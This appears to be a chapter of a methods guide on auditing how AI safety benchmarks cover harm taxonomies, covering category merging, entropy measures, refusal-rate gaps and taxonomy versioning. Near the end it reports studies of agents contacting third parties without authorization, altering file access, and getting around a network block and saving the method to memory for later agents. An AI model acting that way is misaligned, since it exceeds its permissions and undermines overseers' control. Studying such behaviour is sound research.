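Prandi and colleagues, who found five empty categories in six public benchmarks, also added up their counts under the EU code's four main risks. Harmful manipulation accounts for 171,846 questions, or 88.2% of all questions in the benchmarks. But only 642 of those, or 0.37%, carry the label for manipulating, persuading or deceiving people. Hallucination and discriminatory bias make up 94% of the 171,846.

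### Four risk totals in Bench-2-CoP

| Risk | Total (share of all questions) | Largest component | Most direct component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 (88.2%) | Hallucination: 104,640 | Manipulation: 642 |
| CBRN | 3,396 (1.7%) | Using capabilities harmfully: 1,857 | CBRN: 17 |
| Cyber offense | 1,595 (0.8%) | Lawlessness: 1,353 | Offensive cyber: 31 |
| Loss of control | 844 (0.4%) | Misalignment: 813 | Evading human oversight: 0 |

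Three of the seven components of loss of control are among the five empty categories, but the total of 844 hides this. Almost all of that total comes from the misalignment label, and Prandi and colleagues say its questions mostly test knowledge of ethical theories from philosophy exams.

The EU code doesn't state which capabilities and propensities belong to which risk, so the team's own experts decided. They looked for "risk pathways", meaning plausible ways a model's abilities and tendencies could combine to cause harm. A model that makes things up could mislead people, so they put hallucination under harmful manipulation. The two are related, but hallucination isn't a *kind* of manipulation, so in SKOS terms this is a relatedMatch. Only exact and broad matches justify adding one count to another.

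Some components also count towards two risks. The 1,353 lawlessness questions make up 85% of the cyber offense total and 40% of the CBRN total. Without them, cyber offense drops to 242 questions and CBRN to 2,043. If the 1,857 harmful-use labels are mostly errors, as seems likely, only about 186 CBRN questions remain, and 169 of those are about learning new tasks.

Questions can also count twice within a single risk. The judge assigned 212,881 labels to 194,955 questions, so some questions have more than one label, and a question labeled for both hallucination and bias adds two to the manipulation total. This matters less because most hallucination questions come from MMLU and most bias questions come from BBQ, so most of them can't have both labels. Based on the paper's detailed tables, at least 80% of all questions would still fall under harmful manipulation if each counted only once.

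Prandi and colleagues list every component and say that the 88.2% comes almost entirely from hallucination and bias, so a reader can undo the merge. But someone who sees only the four percentages would probably conclude that public benchmarks test manipulation thoroughly.

### How much detail does a mapping lose?

In the invented dataset, nonviolent crimes is the largest category, with 450 prompts: 300 about phishing, 140 about payment fraud and 10 about drug dealing. *Entropy* measures how evenly the prompts are spread over these clusters. If *p* is each cluster's share of the category, the entropy in bits is:

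*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

The shares are 0.667, 0.311 and 0.022, so the entropy is 0.39 + 0.52 + 0.12 = 1.04 bits. Raising 2 to this power gives the *effective number* of clusters, which is the number of equal-sized clusters with the same entropy. Here it is 2^1.04, or about 2.05, so the category's three clusters have only about as much variety as two equal-sized ones.

The same calculation works for the whole mapping. Over the 900 matched prompts, the seven tag clusters have an entropy of 2.41 bits, and the four categories they map to have 1.70 bits. When the auditor replaces tags with categories, 0.72 bits (calculated from unrounded values) are lost, or 30% of the tag clusters' entropy.

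That loss is the *conditional entropy* of the tags given the categories, written *H*(tag | category). It measures how uncertain a reader remains about a prompt's tag after learning its category. The auditor calculates it by averaging the tag entropy within each category, weighted by the category's share of the prompts.

| Category | Prompts | Clusters | Entropy within category (bits) | Effective number | Contribution to loss (bits) |
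|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonviolent crimes | 450 | 3 | 1.04 | 2.05 | 0.52 |
| Privacy | 210 | 2 | 0.86 | 1.82 | 0.20 |
| Hate | 190 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 50 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Researchers often compare two groupings of the same items with the *V-measure*, which combines two scores based on conditional entropy. *Homogeneity* is 1 if every tag cluster falls entirely within one category. *Completeness* is 1 if each category's prompts all fall within a single tag cluster.

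homogeneity = 1 − *H*(category | tag) / *H*(category)

completeness = 1 − *H*(tag | category) / *H*(tag)

For the invented dataset, homogeneity is 1 and completeness is 1 − 0.72/2.41, or 0.70. The V-measure is their harmonic mean, 0.82.

Homogeneity is 1 here because the auditor assigned whole clusters to categories, and it would still be 1 if every assignment were wrong. It becomes informative only when someone relabels the prompts individually. For example, moving the 20 slimming-drug prompts from the earlier example to specialized advice would lower homogeneity to 0.97.

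Completeness also depends on how finely the tagger divides the prompts. If the auditor merged phishing and payment fraud into one cluster before mapping, completeness would rise from 0.70 to 0.86, even though the prompts would be the same and their description less detailed. So a team shouldn't treat high completeness as a goal, but should use the score to show readers how much variety a category table leaves out.

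The zeros in the last column of the table need the most careful reading. The mapping loses nothing in hate or in suicide and self-harm only because each category has a single cluster. These are the two narrowest categories in the audit, yet they get a perfect mapping score. Their effective number of 1 better reflects how narrow they are.

### Crimes that never appear

Entropy describes only the clusters that exist. AILuminate's nonviolent crimes category also includes theft and labor trafficking, but the invented dataset has no prompts about either. Adding two empty clusters to the formula changes nothing, because a share of zero contributes zero. The category's entropy would therefore stay at 1.04 bits no matter how many crimes without prompts its definition included.

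Entropy isn't very sensitive to rare clusters either. If the ten drug dealing prompts disappeared, the effective number would only fall from 2.05 to 1.87. An auditor comparing this figure across versions of the dataset could easily mistake the loss of its only prompts about drugs for a small change in proportions.

To find crimes that are missing altogether, the auditor needs a finer fixed list, and has to write it without looking at the tags. The examples in a category's definition are a reasonable place to start. For nonviolent crimes they give a list like this:

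| Crime | Prompts |
|---|---|
| Fraud and scams | 440 |
| Drug crimes | 10 |
| Theft | 0 |
| Arson | 0 |
| Illegal manufacture of firearms | 0 |
| Hacking | 0 |
| Labor trafficking | 0 |

The category that looked best covered, with half of all matched prompts, has prompts for only two of these seven crimes. Each of the five crimes without prompts needs the same checks as an empty category.

A finer list can still hide gaps within its categories. "Fraud and scams" has 440 prompts, but possibly none about investment fraud or fake charities. No list is detailed enough to rule out every hidden gap, so the auditor has to decide when to stop splitting categories. It makes sense to stop when another split wouldn't change what anyone does, such as which prompts a team writes next or which safeguards it tests.

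### Two merges in published datasets

Sometimes a team merges categories on purpose. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) wanted a safety classifier small enough to run on an ordinary processor. They used a larger guard model, Llama Guard 3, to label about 97,000 prompts from 24 public datasets, then trained several small models to imitate it. They reduced AILuminate's twelve hazards to seven categories. One of these, "physical harm", combines violent crimes with indiscriminate weapons, so requests for help with a stabbing and for a nerve agent recipe get the same label.

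The team merged these hazards because public data on some of them, including weapons, was too scarce to support a separate category, and because prompts about violence and weapons share features that a classifier can learn together. To compare results with AILuminate, the team expands each category back into its original hazards, which it calls "lossy but consistent". The expansion is consistent because a "physical harm" label always expands to the same two hazards, and lossy because you can't tell from the label which one the prompt was about.

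The merge affects test scores as well as counts. The team's main test uses AILuminate prompts, 200 of which belong under physical harm. AILuminate gives every hazard the same number of prompts, so roughly 100 should cover violent crimes and 100 should cover weapons. A model that caught 150 of the 200 might have caught 75 of each, or all 100 violent crimes prompts and only 50 of the weapons prompts. Llama Guard 3 scored an F1 of 0.775 for physical harm on this test, its best result in any category, but that score doesn't show whether it performed similarly on both hazards or much better on one.

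The merge could also have hidden the weapons gap in the invented dataset. Physical harm, one of the seven merged categories, would start at zero because the dataset has no prompts about weapons or violent crimes. If someone then added 200 prompts about assault, the category's count would rise to 200, and the table would no longer show that weapons prompts were missing.

*SafeAtlas-VL*, a dataset of 1.5 million training examples about images and conversations based on them, divides 15 harm categories into 55 subcategories, but the harm labels in the released dataset use the 15 parent categories. The subcategories helped find varied images. For each one, language models wrote keywords and more than 150 descriptions of scenes. Software then matched each candidate image to the closest of all the descriptions, provided the match was good enough.

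Two later steps also ignored the subcategories. The team balanced its final selection by harm category, by how unsafe each item was, and by whether the label applied to an image, a request or a response, so a subcategory could shrink to almost nothing while its parent stayed large. Human reviewers then checked 100 images from each of the 15 categories, along with a request and a response for each image, and judged 94.3% of the 4,500 items correct. But if a subcategory supplied 1% of its parent's images, a random sample of 100 would miss it about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰).

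This merge is easier to undo than the first. The paper shows an example image for each of the 55 subcategories, so none was empty when the team collected the images. The construction records also list the subcategory and scene description that each image matched, so anyone with those records could count the final images by subcategory in a few minutes. However, the count would only reflect which description each image resembled most, and no person has confirmed most of the matches.

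### Do the differences inside a category matter?

It matters which kinds of hate speech a test includes, because models don't treat them all alike. Zeng and colleagues found large differences when they tested 22 models on AIR 2024's most detailed categories. These were models of 2024, such as Claude 3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, so the results aren't a guide to current models.

The models refused hate speech more consistently than any other category. All of them refused most prompts attacking people for their age, but many had low refusal rates for hate speech about gender, occupation or genetic information. In the suicide and self-injury category, models generally had lower refusal rates for prompts about cutting than for prompts about suicide or eating disorders.

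The same thing happened in categories with lower scores. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused requests for medical advice more often than requests for legal advice. It also did well on automated decision making overall but was weaker on decisions about who qualifies for education. Claude 3 Haiku refused most kinds of political persuasion but not requests for political advertisements. A low refusal rate isn't always a fault, since a careful answer to a legal question may be more useful than a refusal. But developers need to know about a gap to decide whether it is acceptable.

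The invented dataset's self-harm prompts are all about disordered eating, which the 2024 models handled better than cutting. Its hate prompts are all about ethnicity, so they would have missed the weaknesses on gender and occupation. A model with the same pattern of refusals would score better on self-harm than it should, and readers couldn't tell from the category table.

A large cluster can also hide a small one that *is* in the data. Suppose a model refuses 290 of the 300 phishing prompts, 130 of the 140 about payment fraud and just 1 of the 10 about drug dealing. Its refusal rate for nonviolent crimes is 421 out of 450, or 94%, even though it helps with 9 of the 10 drug dealing prompts.

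Researchers in medical imaging call this problem *hidden stratification*. A model can perform well on a labeled class overall while doing badly on a subgroup that the label doesn't separate. In the best-known example, a model looks for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Many of the patients already have a chest tube from treatment, so the model can score well partly by recognizing the tube. It does worse on untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis. Doctors had to re-label the images to discover this. An auditor who has kept the induced tags already has labels for many of the subgroups and only needs to calculate a separate score for each.

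#### Policies that agree only on the heading

Merging can also hide differences between documents. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* warns that two policies may share a second-level category but have nothing in common at the fourth level, where the specific prohibitions are.

Policies can differ widely even within a third-level category such as harassment. All the company policies in the study mention harassment, which AIR 2024 divides into 11 specific risks, such as bullying, threats, trolling and doxxing (publishing someone's private information). No policy covers more than six of them. Two companies could each list five of these risks with none in common, and both could truthfully claim to prohibit harassment.

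The category "celebrating suffering" has a similar problem. Cohere's guidelines prohibit belittling victims or violent events, Mistral's terms prohibit denying well-documented atrocities such as the Holocaust, and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Baidu prohibit glorifying or whitewashing wars of aggression. All four companies would get the same mark in a table of third-level categories.

But broad agreement sometimes extends to the details. The same study found that rules on automated decision making in the European Union, the United States and China all mention biased algorithms, lack of human oversight and mistaken decisions. This case can be told apart from harassment only by looking at the lower level.

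This affects the earlier comparison, in which SALAD-Bench covered 32 of AIR 2024's 45 third-level categories. Zeng and colleagues chose that level because very broad categories would have made the comparison uninformative and very narrow ones would have made accurate mapping difficult. But a benchmark could count as covering harassment if it had prompts about threats and nothing on the other ten risks, so the figure of 32 doesn't measure how much of each category SALAD-Bench tests.

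### Are broad categories necessary?

Benchmark designers can reply that narrow categories have too few prompts to be useful. For example, AIR-Bench, Zeng's team's benchmark, has 5,694 prompts. That averages about 127 for each of the 45 third-level categories, enough to estimate a refusal rate to within roughly 10 percentage points, but only 18 for each of the 314 fourth-level categories. If a model refuses 9 of 18 prompts, the 95% interval for its refusal rate runs from 26% to 74%.

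Zeng and colleagues started with five to ten basic prompts per category, then rewrote each one in an uncommon dialect and again with an appeal to authority. Eighteen prompts amount to only about six different requests in three versions each. All 22 models also answered the same prompts, so if the ones about cutting happened to be milder than the ones about suicide, most models would refuse them less often for that reason alone. The differences within hate speech and self-injury are good reasons to write more prompts on those subjects, but they aren't precise measurements.

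One hundred prompts for each fourth-level category would total 31,400, more than five times as many as AIR-Bench has. Few teams have the resources to write and check that many.

Narrow labels are also harder to assign correctly. Even with just seven categories, the classifiers that da Cruz Filho and colleagues trained were much better at detecting harm than at categorizing it. Their best small generative model blocked 71% of harmful prompts, and more than 99% of what it blocked was harmful. Its average F1 for choosing the right category was only about 0.50 on the AILuminate prompts. If a developer only needs to block harmful requests, finer categories may add very little.

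These are strong arguments for reporting scores by broad category. But the same experiment gives less support to the idea that merging categories makes labels more reliable. The team kept self-harm as a separate category even though it had only about 1,300 training examples. DistilBERT, one of the small models, scored an F1 of 0.67 on self-harm but 0.37 on "sensitive information", a broad category that merges privacy and intellectual property. Self-harm has a clear meaning and may simply be easier to recognize, so this isn't a fair test of merging.

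The results for harmful advice support the same conclusion. The team widened AILuminate's specialized advice hazard to include other harms delivered as advice. Every model scored poorly on the widened category, with an F1 of around 0.20 on the full set of test prompts. The team attributes this to the wider definition, because the models often labeled such advice as safe or as the crime it described. But the wider definition can't be the whole explanation, since scores were also weak (0.29 to 0.42) on the AILuminate prompts, which cover only the original hazard.

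An auditor can report broad categories and still keep the narrow labels, since storing each tag in its own column takes almost no effort. Many tagging errors don't change the category totals. If a judge mistakes a phishing prompt for payment fraud, the tag is wrong but the prompt still counts under nonviolent crimes.

Small counts are also enough for some questions. Ten prompts about drug dealing are too few for a reliable refusal rate, but one prompt that a person has checked is enough to show that the dataset includes the subject. The auditor can therefore use broad categories to estimate rates and narrow ones to list which subjects are present or absent. In the invented dataset, the row for nonviolent crimes could then read "450 prompts, 67% about phishing, 2 of 7 listed crimes present", and a team would know to write prompts for the other five.

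Some merges are harmless even in a published table. Phishing and payment fraud can share a row if the same people would use the same safeguards to address a weakness in either one. Violent crimes and indiscriminate weapons need separate rows, at least for a developer covered by the EU code, which requires a separate assessment of CBRN risk. If the developer keeps only a count for "physical harm", it will have to reread the prompts to find out whether any were about weapons.

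## When should the taxonomy change to fit the tags?

The 100 prompts about chatbot dependence still match no AILuminate hazard. Reporting them as unmatched is accurate, but if every new batch of data brings more of them, it may eventually make more sense to change the list of hazards. Researchers have taken four approaches to this, which differ mainly in how much detail they give up to keep counts comparable.

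### Keep the public standard

The simplest policy is to leave the taxonomy unchanged. When da Cruz Filho and colleagues built their small safety classifier around AILuminate, they argued that nobody can compare or cite verdicts that rest on a home-made taxonomy. They met this problem in their own work, where they couldn't score guard models such as ShieldGemma and WildGuard directly against their classifiers because those models use different hazard lists.

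The main objection is that harms missing from a standard don't get counted. Even this team didn't follow AILuminate exactly. Besides merging hazards, it added a category for leaks of confidential corporate information, which it says no public standard covers, and left out elections and disinformation because that part of the standard wasn't stable yet.

### Add local categories

A team can instead keep the standard and add its own categories. It can then classify new harms without waiting for a working group to agree, but it has to keep its additions out of the standard counts.

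Da Cruz Filho's team had no public data on corporate leaks to train a separate category, so it put them under "sensitive information" with privacy and intellectual property. When the team converts its results back to AILuminate hazards, a request to leak a company's merger plans counts toward both privacy and intellectual property, although neither hazard was written to cover it.

Local categories also multiply, and teams may define the same one differently. One team's "chatbot dependence" might cover only emotional attachment, while another's includes students who can't write an essay without help. AEGIS2.0 has this weakness in its "immoral or unethical" category, which it made from free text. A local category needs a written definition with examples of what it excludes, or its count will mean little to anyone else.

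### Store fine labels and derive the coarse ones

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes two guard models that Astroware AI trained mostly on prompts that language models wrote to order. Before generating any prompts, the team defined 2,940 subcategories. These are grouped into 490 categories, then into 75 labels that the guard models learn to produce, and finally into safe or unsafe. Users see a short label, while the developers can trace a missed prompt back to its subcategory.

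The team claims that a taxonomy's level of detail limits how complete the coverage can be. If developers ask a language model for prompts about violence, it will keep producing a few typical kinds. If they ask for each subcategory in turn, it has to cover them all. The team rightly applies this claim only to synthetic data, because a collected dataset can contain a harm that nobody has listed. Coarse labels on collected data instead limit what an auditor can report.

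Fine labels can also serve several coarse lists. HaloGuard has separate policies for eating disorders and self-harm, while AILuminate puts disordered eating under suicide and self-harm. An auditor who has stored the tag "disordered eating" can count cases under either list. This works only if each fine label fits within one category in every list. "Weapon making" does not, so an auditor would have to split it first.

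The objection is that thousands of labels are hard to assign correctly, and it is hard to find enough examples for each. Astroware's team acknowledges three risks: too few examples per subcategory, inconsistent boundaries and wrong labels. It generates more prompts for subcategories that have too few, but an auditor can't do that when describing existing data. The team's smaller model averaged an F1 of 90.9 out of 100 on seven benchmarks, ahead of much larger open models. That score reflects the whole training recipe, including a harmless counterpart for every harmful subcategory, so it doesn't show whether such detailed labels were worth it.

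A detailed taxonomy can still omit some harms. None of HaloGuard's 29 harmful policies has chatbot dependence in its name, and one of the 29 is a general catch-all.

Galdon Clavell and colleagues keep new concepts in a separate layer of the taxonomy they maintain at Eticas, an AI auditing company. Version 3.0.0 has 70 active subcategories, 32 "established" and 38 "emerging". To become established, a concept needs a stable definition, mappings to outside frameworks, and a list of the ways the risk shows up. Risks from AI agents entered version 1.1 as an emerging category with seven subcategories and became established in version 1.2, after the team collected mappings and tried some tests.

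The emerging layer lets auditors tag something new before anyone commits to a permanent category. But Eticas publishes only the established layer, so outsiders can't see or use more than half of its subcategories. And if the team strictly requires each promoted harm to map to an outside framework, a harm that no framework lists, such as grief over a discontinued AI companion, could never be promoted. An auditor who borrows the idea should publish the emerging layer and drop the mapping requirement.

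### Keep free descriptions beside fixed labels

Some descriptions may never need to become categories. Kids Help Phone, a Canadian crisis service for young people, labels its text conversations with a fixed list of issues such as anxiety and depression. In *Keyphrase Generative Representation of Youth Crisis Conversations Beyond Static Taxonomies*, Badawi, Aitken and colleagues (2026) expanded this list from 19 labels to 39 with help from the service's staff. They then had a language model, Llama 3, write up to five short phrases about each conversation.

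Three trained crisis responders reviewed each of 129 conversations from a collection of 703,975. They judged 81% of the phrases accurate. The phrases also covered subjects missing from even the longer list, including forced marriage, immigration problems and the burden of caring for someone.

The responders' other ratings were less impressive. They agreed that the phrases were useful for understanding the conversations in 75% of responses, compared with 61% for the 39 labels. But they agreed that the phrases captured subtle details, a main reason for adding them, in only 56% of responses, compared with 53% for the labels. In the abstract, 74% is the share of phrases that "improved clarity", while in the results section it is the share of respondents who thought the phrases covered the most relevant topics.

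Reported accuracy on the expanded list is 96%, but a model can score well on this measure by not assigning most of the 39 labels. On average, Llama 3 found only 67% of the labels that all three responders had ranked in their top two.

The team also tested whether the phrases help staff find conversations on a subject for a report. For bullying, 14 of the 20 conversations found through the phrases were relevant, compared with 5 of 20 from an analyst's keyword search. For body image, the figures were 11 of 15 and 8 of 15. The samples are small and don't show how many relevant conversations each method missed. Recall is 100% for both methods, but accuracy equals precision in every case, so the test must have left out all the conversations that a method rejected.

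The main objection to free descriptions is that they are hard to count. Badawi and colleagues tried several ways of converting the phrases back into the original 19 labels:

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.16 | 0.55 | 0.23 |
| Phrase contains the label's name | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Phrase contains the name or a related term | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Phrase is close in meaning to a related term, same threshold for all labels | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
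| Same, with a tuned threshold for each label | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Earlier classifier that assigned labels directly | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.71 |

One method did worse than guessing, and the best ones fell well short of the earlier classifier. A team that wants both phrases and fixed labels should assign each from the original text.

*Taxonomy of User Needs and Actions* (Shelby, Diaz and Prabhakaran, 2025) criticizes taxonomies that a language model derives from a single collection of conversations. These taxonomies fit that collection well, but researchers have to redo them for each new dataset, which makes it difficult to compare one system's users with another's.

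A combination works best for a coverage audit. The auditor can store the induced tags, report AILuminate counts from them, and list any local categories in separate rows. The auditor still has to decide which tags should get their own category.

### Why frequency can't decide

As the Reddit posts showed, a minimum count favors common nuisances over rare, severe harms, even though it looks objective. With a cut-off of 20 prompts, four requests for help with poisoning a reservoir would get no category.

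The same problem arises with the behavior of AI agents. *Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026) studied what agents do after a harmless error, such as a missing file or a broken link. Among the more serious behaviors of agents running on GPT-5, it counted 192 cases of unauthorized outreach to third parties, including drafted emails as well as sent ones. In only 13 cases did agents change or try to change who could access a protected file. The rarer behavior still needs its own category, because one successful change can expose the file to other people.

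Counts also depend on how a dataset was built. The invented dataset has 300 phishing prompts because somebody chose to write or collect that many, so the count doesn't measure how common phishing is. Shelby and colleagues allowed for this by checking their draft taxonomy against earlier research, which added kinds of request that had hardly appeared in their conversations, such as help identifying something the user only half remembers.

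It is better to record severity separately. *HaloGuard 1.0* sorts its policies into four risk tiers and puts chemical and biological weapons in the strictest, however few prompts are about them.

### Legal categories

If an auditor moves covert surveillance from privacy to nonviolent crimes in a private copy of AILuminate, the only thing lost is comparability. Legal categories are different because they determine what a company must do. The European Union's AI Act bans social scoring in Article 5, and Article 10 requires developers of high-risk systems to manage their data in ways that address bias. A company may file both under "discrimination" in its own database, but good data management won't make social scoring legal, and only lawmakers can change the legal categories.

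For this reason, Galdon Clavell and colleagues separate their mappings to laws and auditable standards from their mappings to guidance and to research taxonomies. But they don't always distinguish between legal provisions. They record both the social scoring ban and the general duty on bias as close matches for the same risk, worse outcomes for protected groups, even though they warn that the ban is narrower than the duty. By their own account, the ban should be a narrow match.

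An auditor can divide a legal category into finer tags for internal use, as long as each tag stays linked to the legal text. But a legal category that no prompt matches has to stay in the table, with a count of zero.

### Discovery and measurement

Jha and colleagues separated finding new categories from counting them, and gave language models different instructions for each stage.

In the discovery stage, a model read records of agents' runs and listed anything that might be harmful. The researchers gave it examples but told it they weren't exhaustive. They asked it to list too much rather than too little and to support each entry with an exact quotation. Another model then grouped the results into draft categories, with instructions to "preserve rare but important harms". Each draft category needed a definition, inclusion and exclusion rules, and examples of near misses. After expert review,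 the final list had 13 behaviors.

In the measurement stage, a model received the finished list, which the researchers called "frozen", and could assign a behavior to a record only if the record contained enough evidence. If the list could change during this stage, the model might apply different definitions to the first and last records.

*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that tests how well language models judge conversations, used a different discovery method. The researchers started with a list of flaws from earlier research. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro check the list against sample conversations from two existing benchmarks and propose a new type of flaw whenever the list didn't cover a conversation. They then reviewed every proposal and merged or dropped types that overlapped, which left seven types. This method is efficient, but a model that sees the list first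 may tend to fit everything into it. To find harms that a taxonomy lacks, it's safer to tag the items first and show the model the taxonomy afterwards.

#### A rule for adding, splitting and merging

The auditor should write down the rule before looking at the candidates. Galdon Clavell's team bases its rule on testing. It splits a risk if assessing it would take two different methods, and it merges risks that auditors would always test together. For harmful prompts, a workable version would be:

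- **Add** a category if an unmatched tag passes the earlier test for a missing harm. Severe harms need no minimum count.
- **Split** a category if its parts need different tests or safeguards, or if an outside list that the team reports against separates them.
- **Merge** categories only if one test always covers both and no such list separates them.

Under this rule, the auditor could merge phishing and payment fraud but might have to split disordered eating because of its slimming-drug prompts.

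#### Why the new scheme needs new data

If an auditor adds a category for every misfit, the whole dataset will match the revised taxonomy by design, so the taxonomy needs a test on fresh prompts. If 30 of the next 500 prompts don't fit, the match rate to report is the 94% measured on this new data.

Jha and colleagues built their list from GPT-5's runs and then used it to measure GPT-5 and other models, so it probably fits GPT-5 best. In a small trial with Claude Opus 4.8, one agent found a way around a network block and saved the instructions to its permanent memory, where later agents could use them. The list has a behavior for getting around remote access controls but none specifically for passing the method on.

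The researchers let the measuring model flag harmful behavior outside the list, which it did in 0.05% of pilot records and never in the final evaluation. But they also wrote in their instructions that the "other" label should be extremely rare or absent, so the lack of flags is weak evidence that the list was complete.

They did better at testing whether people and the model applied the list the same way. A blind review by experts led them to broaden one category, split another and rewrite the severity guidance. When they then repeated the measurement on 260 GPT-5 behaviors, the experts and the model agreed on 96.5% of the labels. This is good evidence that the categories are clear, but it can't show whether the list needs a fourteenth category.

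Holding back a random half of the dataset is another way to get fresh data, but it can cause discovery to miss rare harms. If a harm has only four prompts, the half used for discovery will contain none of them about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). It's better to search the whole dataset for new categories and test them on the next batch.

#### When to stop

Discovery could go on forever, so the auditor needs a stopping rule. Shelby and colleagues set theirs in advance. They were classifying what users ask chatbots to do, and they would stop once more conversations produced no new categories at the top two levels of their taxonomy. The taxonomy also had to have five qualities, which they took from earlier work on taxonomy design:

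- **Conciseness:** it has few enough categories to be usable.
- **Robustness:** the categories distinguish items clearly.
- **Comprehensiveness:** every item, or every item in a random sample, has a place.
- **Extendibility:** people can add categories easily.
- **Explanatory power:** a category reveals something useful about the items in it.

The researchers developed the taxonomy on 899 conversations and tested it on 294 new ones. All 1,247 user messages in the test fit the taxonomy, and no new category appeared at the top two levels, which have 6 and 14 categories.

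Testing on new conversations was the right approach, but the result is weaker than it looks. The rule didn't cover the third level, which has 57 types of request and is where a rare type would most likely appear. The taxonomy includes a category for uninterpretable messages, which makes a perfect fit easier. One of the researchers did all the labeling in the test. Even if every label was right, up to about 1% of similar conversations could contain something new at the top two levels, according to the 3/*n* formula.

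An auditor should apply the stopping rule at the finest level of the harm taxonomy, and the stop shouldn't be permanent. For example, the auditor can stop looking for new harms after 300 new prompts without one, then check again when the next batch arrives.

#### Versions and old data

Each label needs to include the version of the taxonomy used to assign it. Galdon Clavell and colleagues tested for personal data leaks under version 2.0.0 of their taxonomy and still report the result under that version. Version 3.0.0 broadened the risk and renamed it "sensitive information leakage". The old identifier now redirects to the new one, which keeps links working, but the old counts cover only personal data leaks and can't be used as counts of the broader risk.

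Without re-labelling, a new version can make growth look like decline. Suppose the invented auditor adds a local category for stalking. The auditor moves all 60 covert surveillance prompts into it, previously counted under privacy, and 10 of the 150 home address prompts, which turn out to be about tracking down a former partner. The following year, the team adds 40 ordinary home address prompts and 15 about covert surveillance.

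| Category | Year 1, old version | Year 1, re-labeled | Year 2, new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 210 | 140 | 180 |
| Stalking | No category | 70 | 85 |

The re-labeled column shows that the dataset gained 40 privacy prompts. Readers who saw only the first and last columns would think it had lost 30. Moving the whole surveillance cluster wouldn't have been enough, because the 10 home address prompts were in a different cluster. Someone has to reread every cluster that the new category might draw from.

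The auditor should keep the old labels and publish counts under both versions for the year the version changes. If the original prompts are no longer available to re-label, the auditor should mark a break between the two versions in the table.
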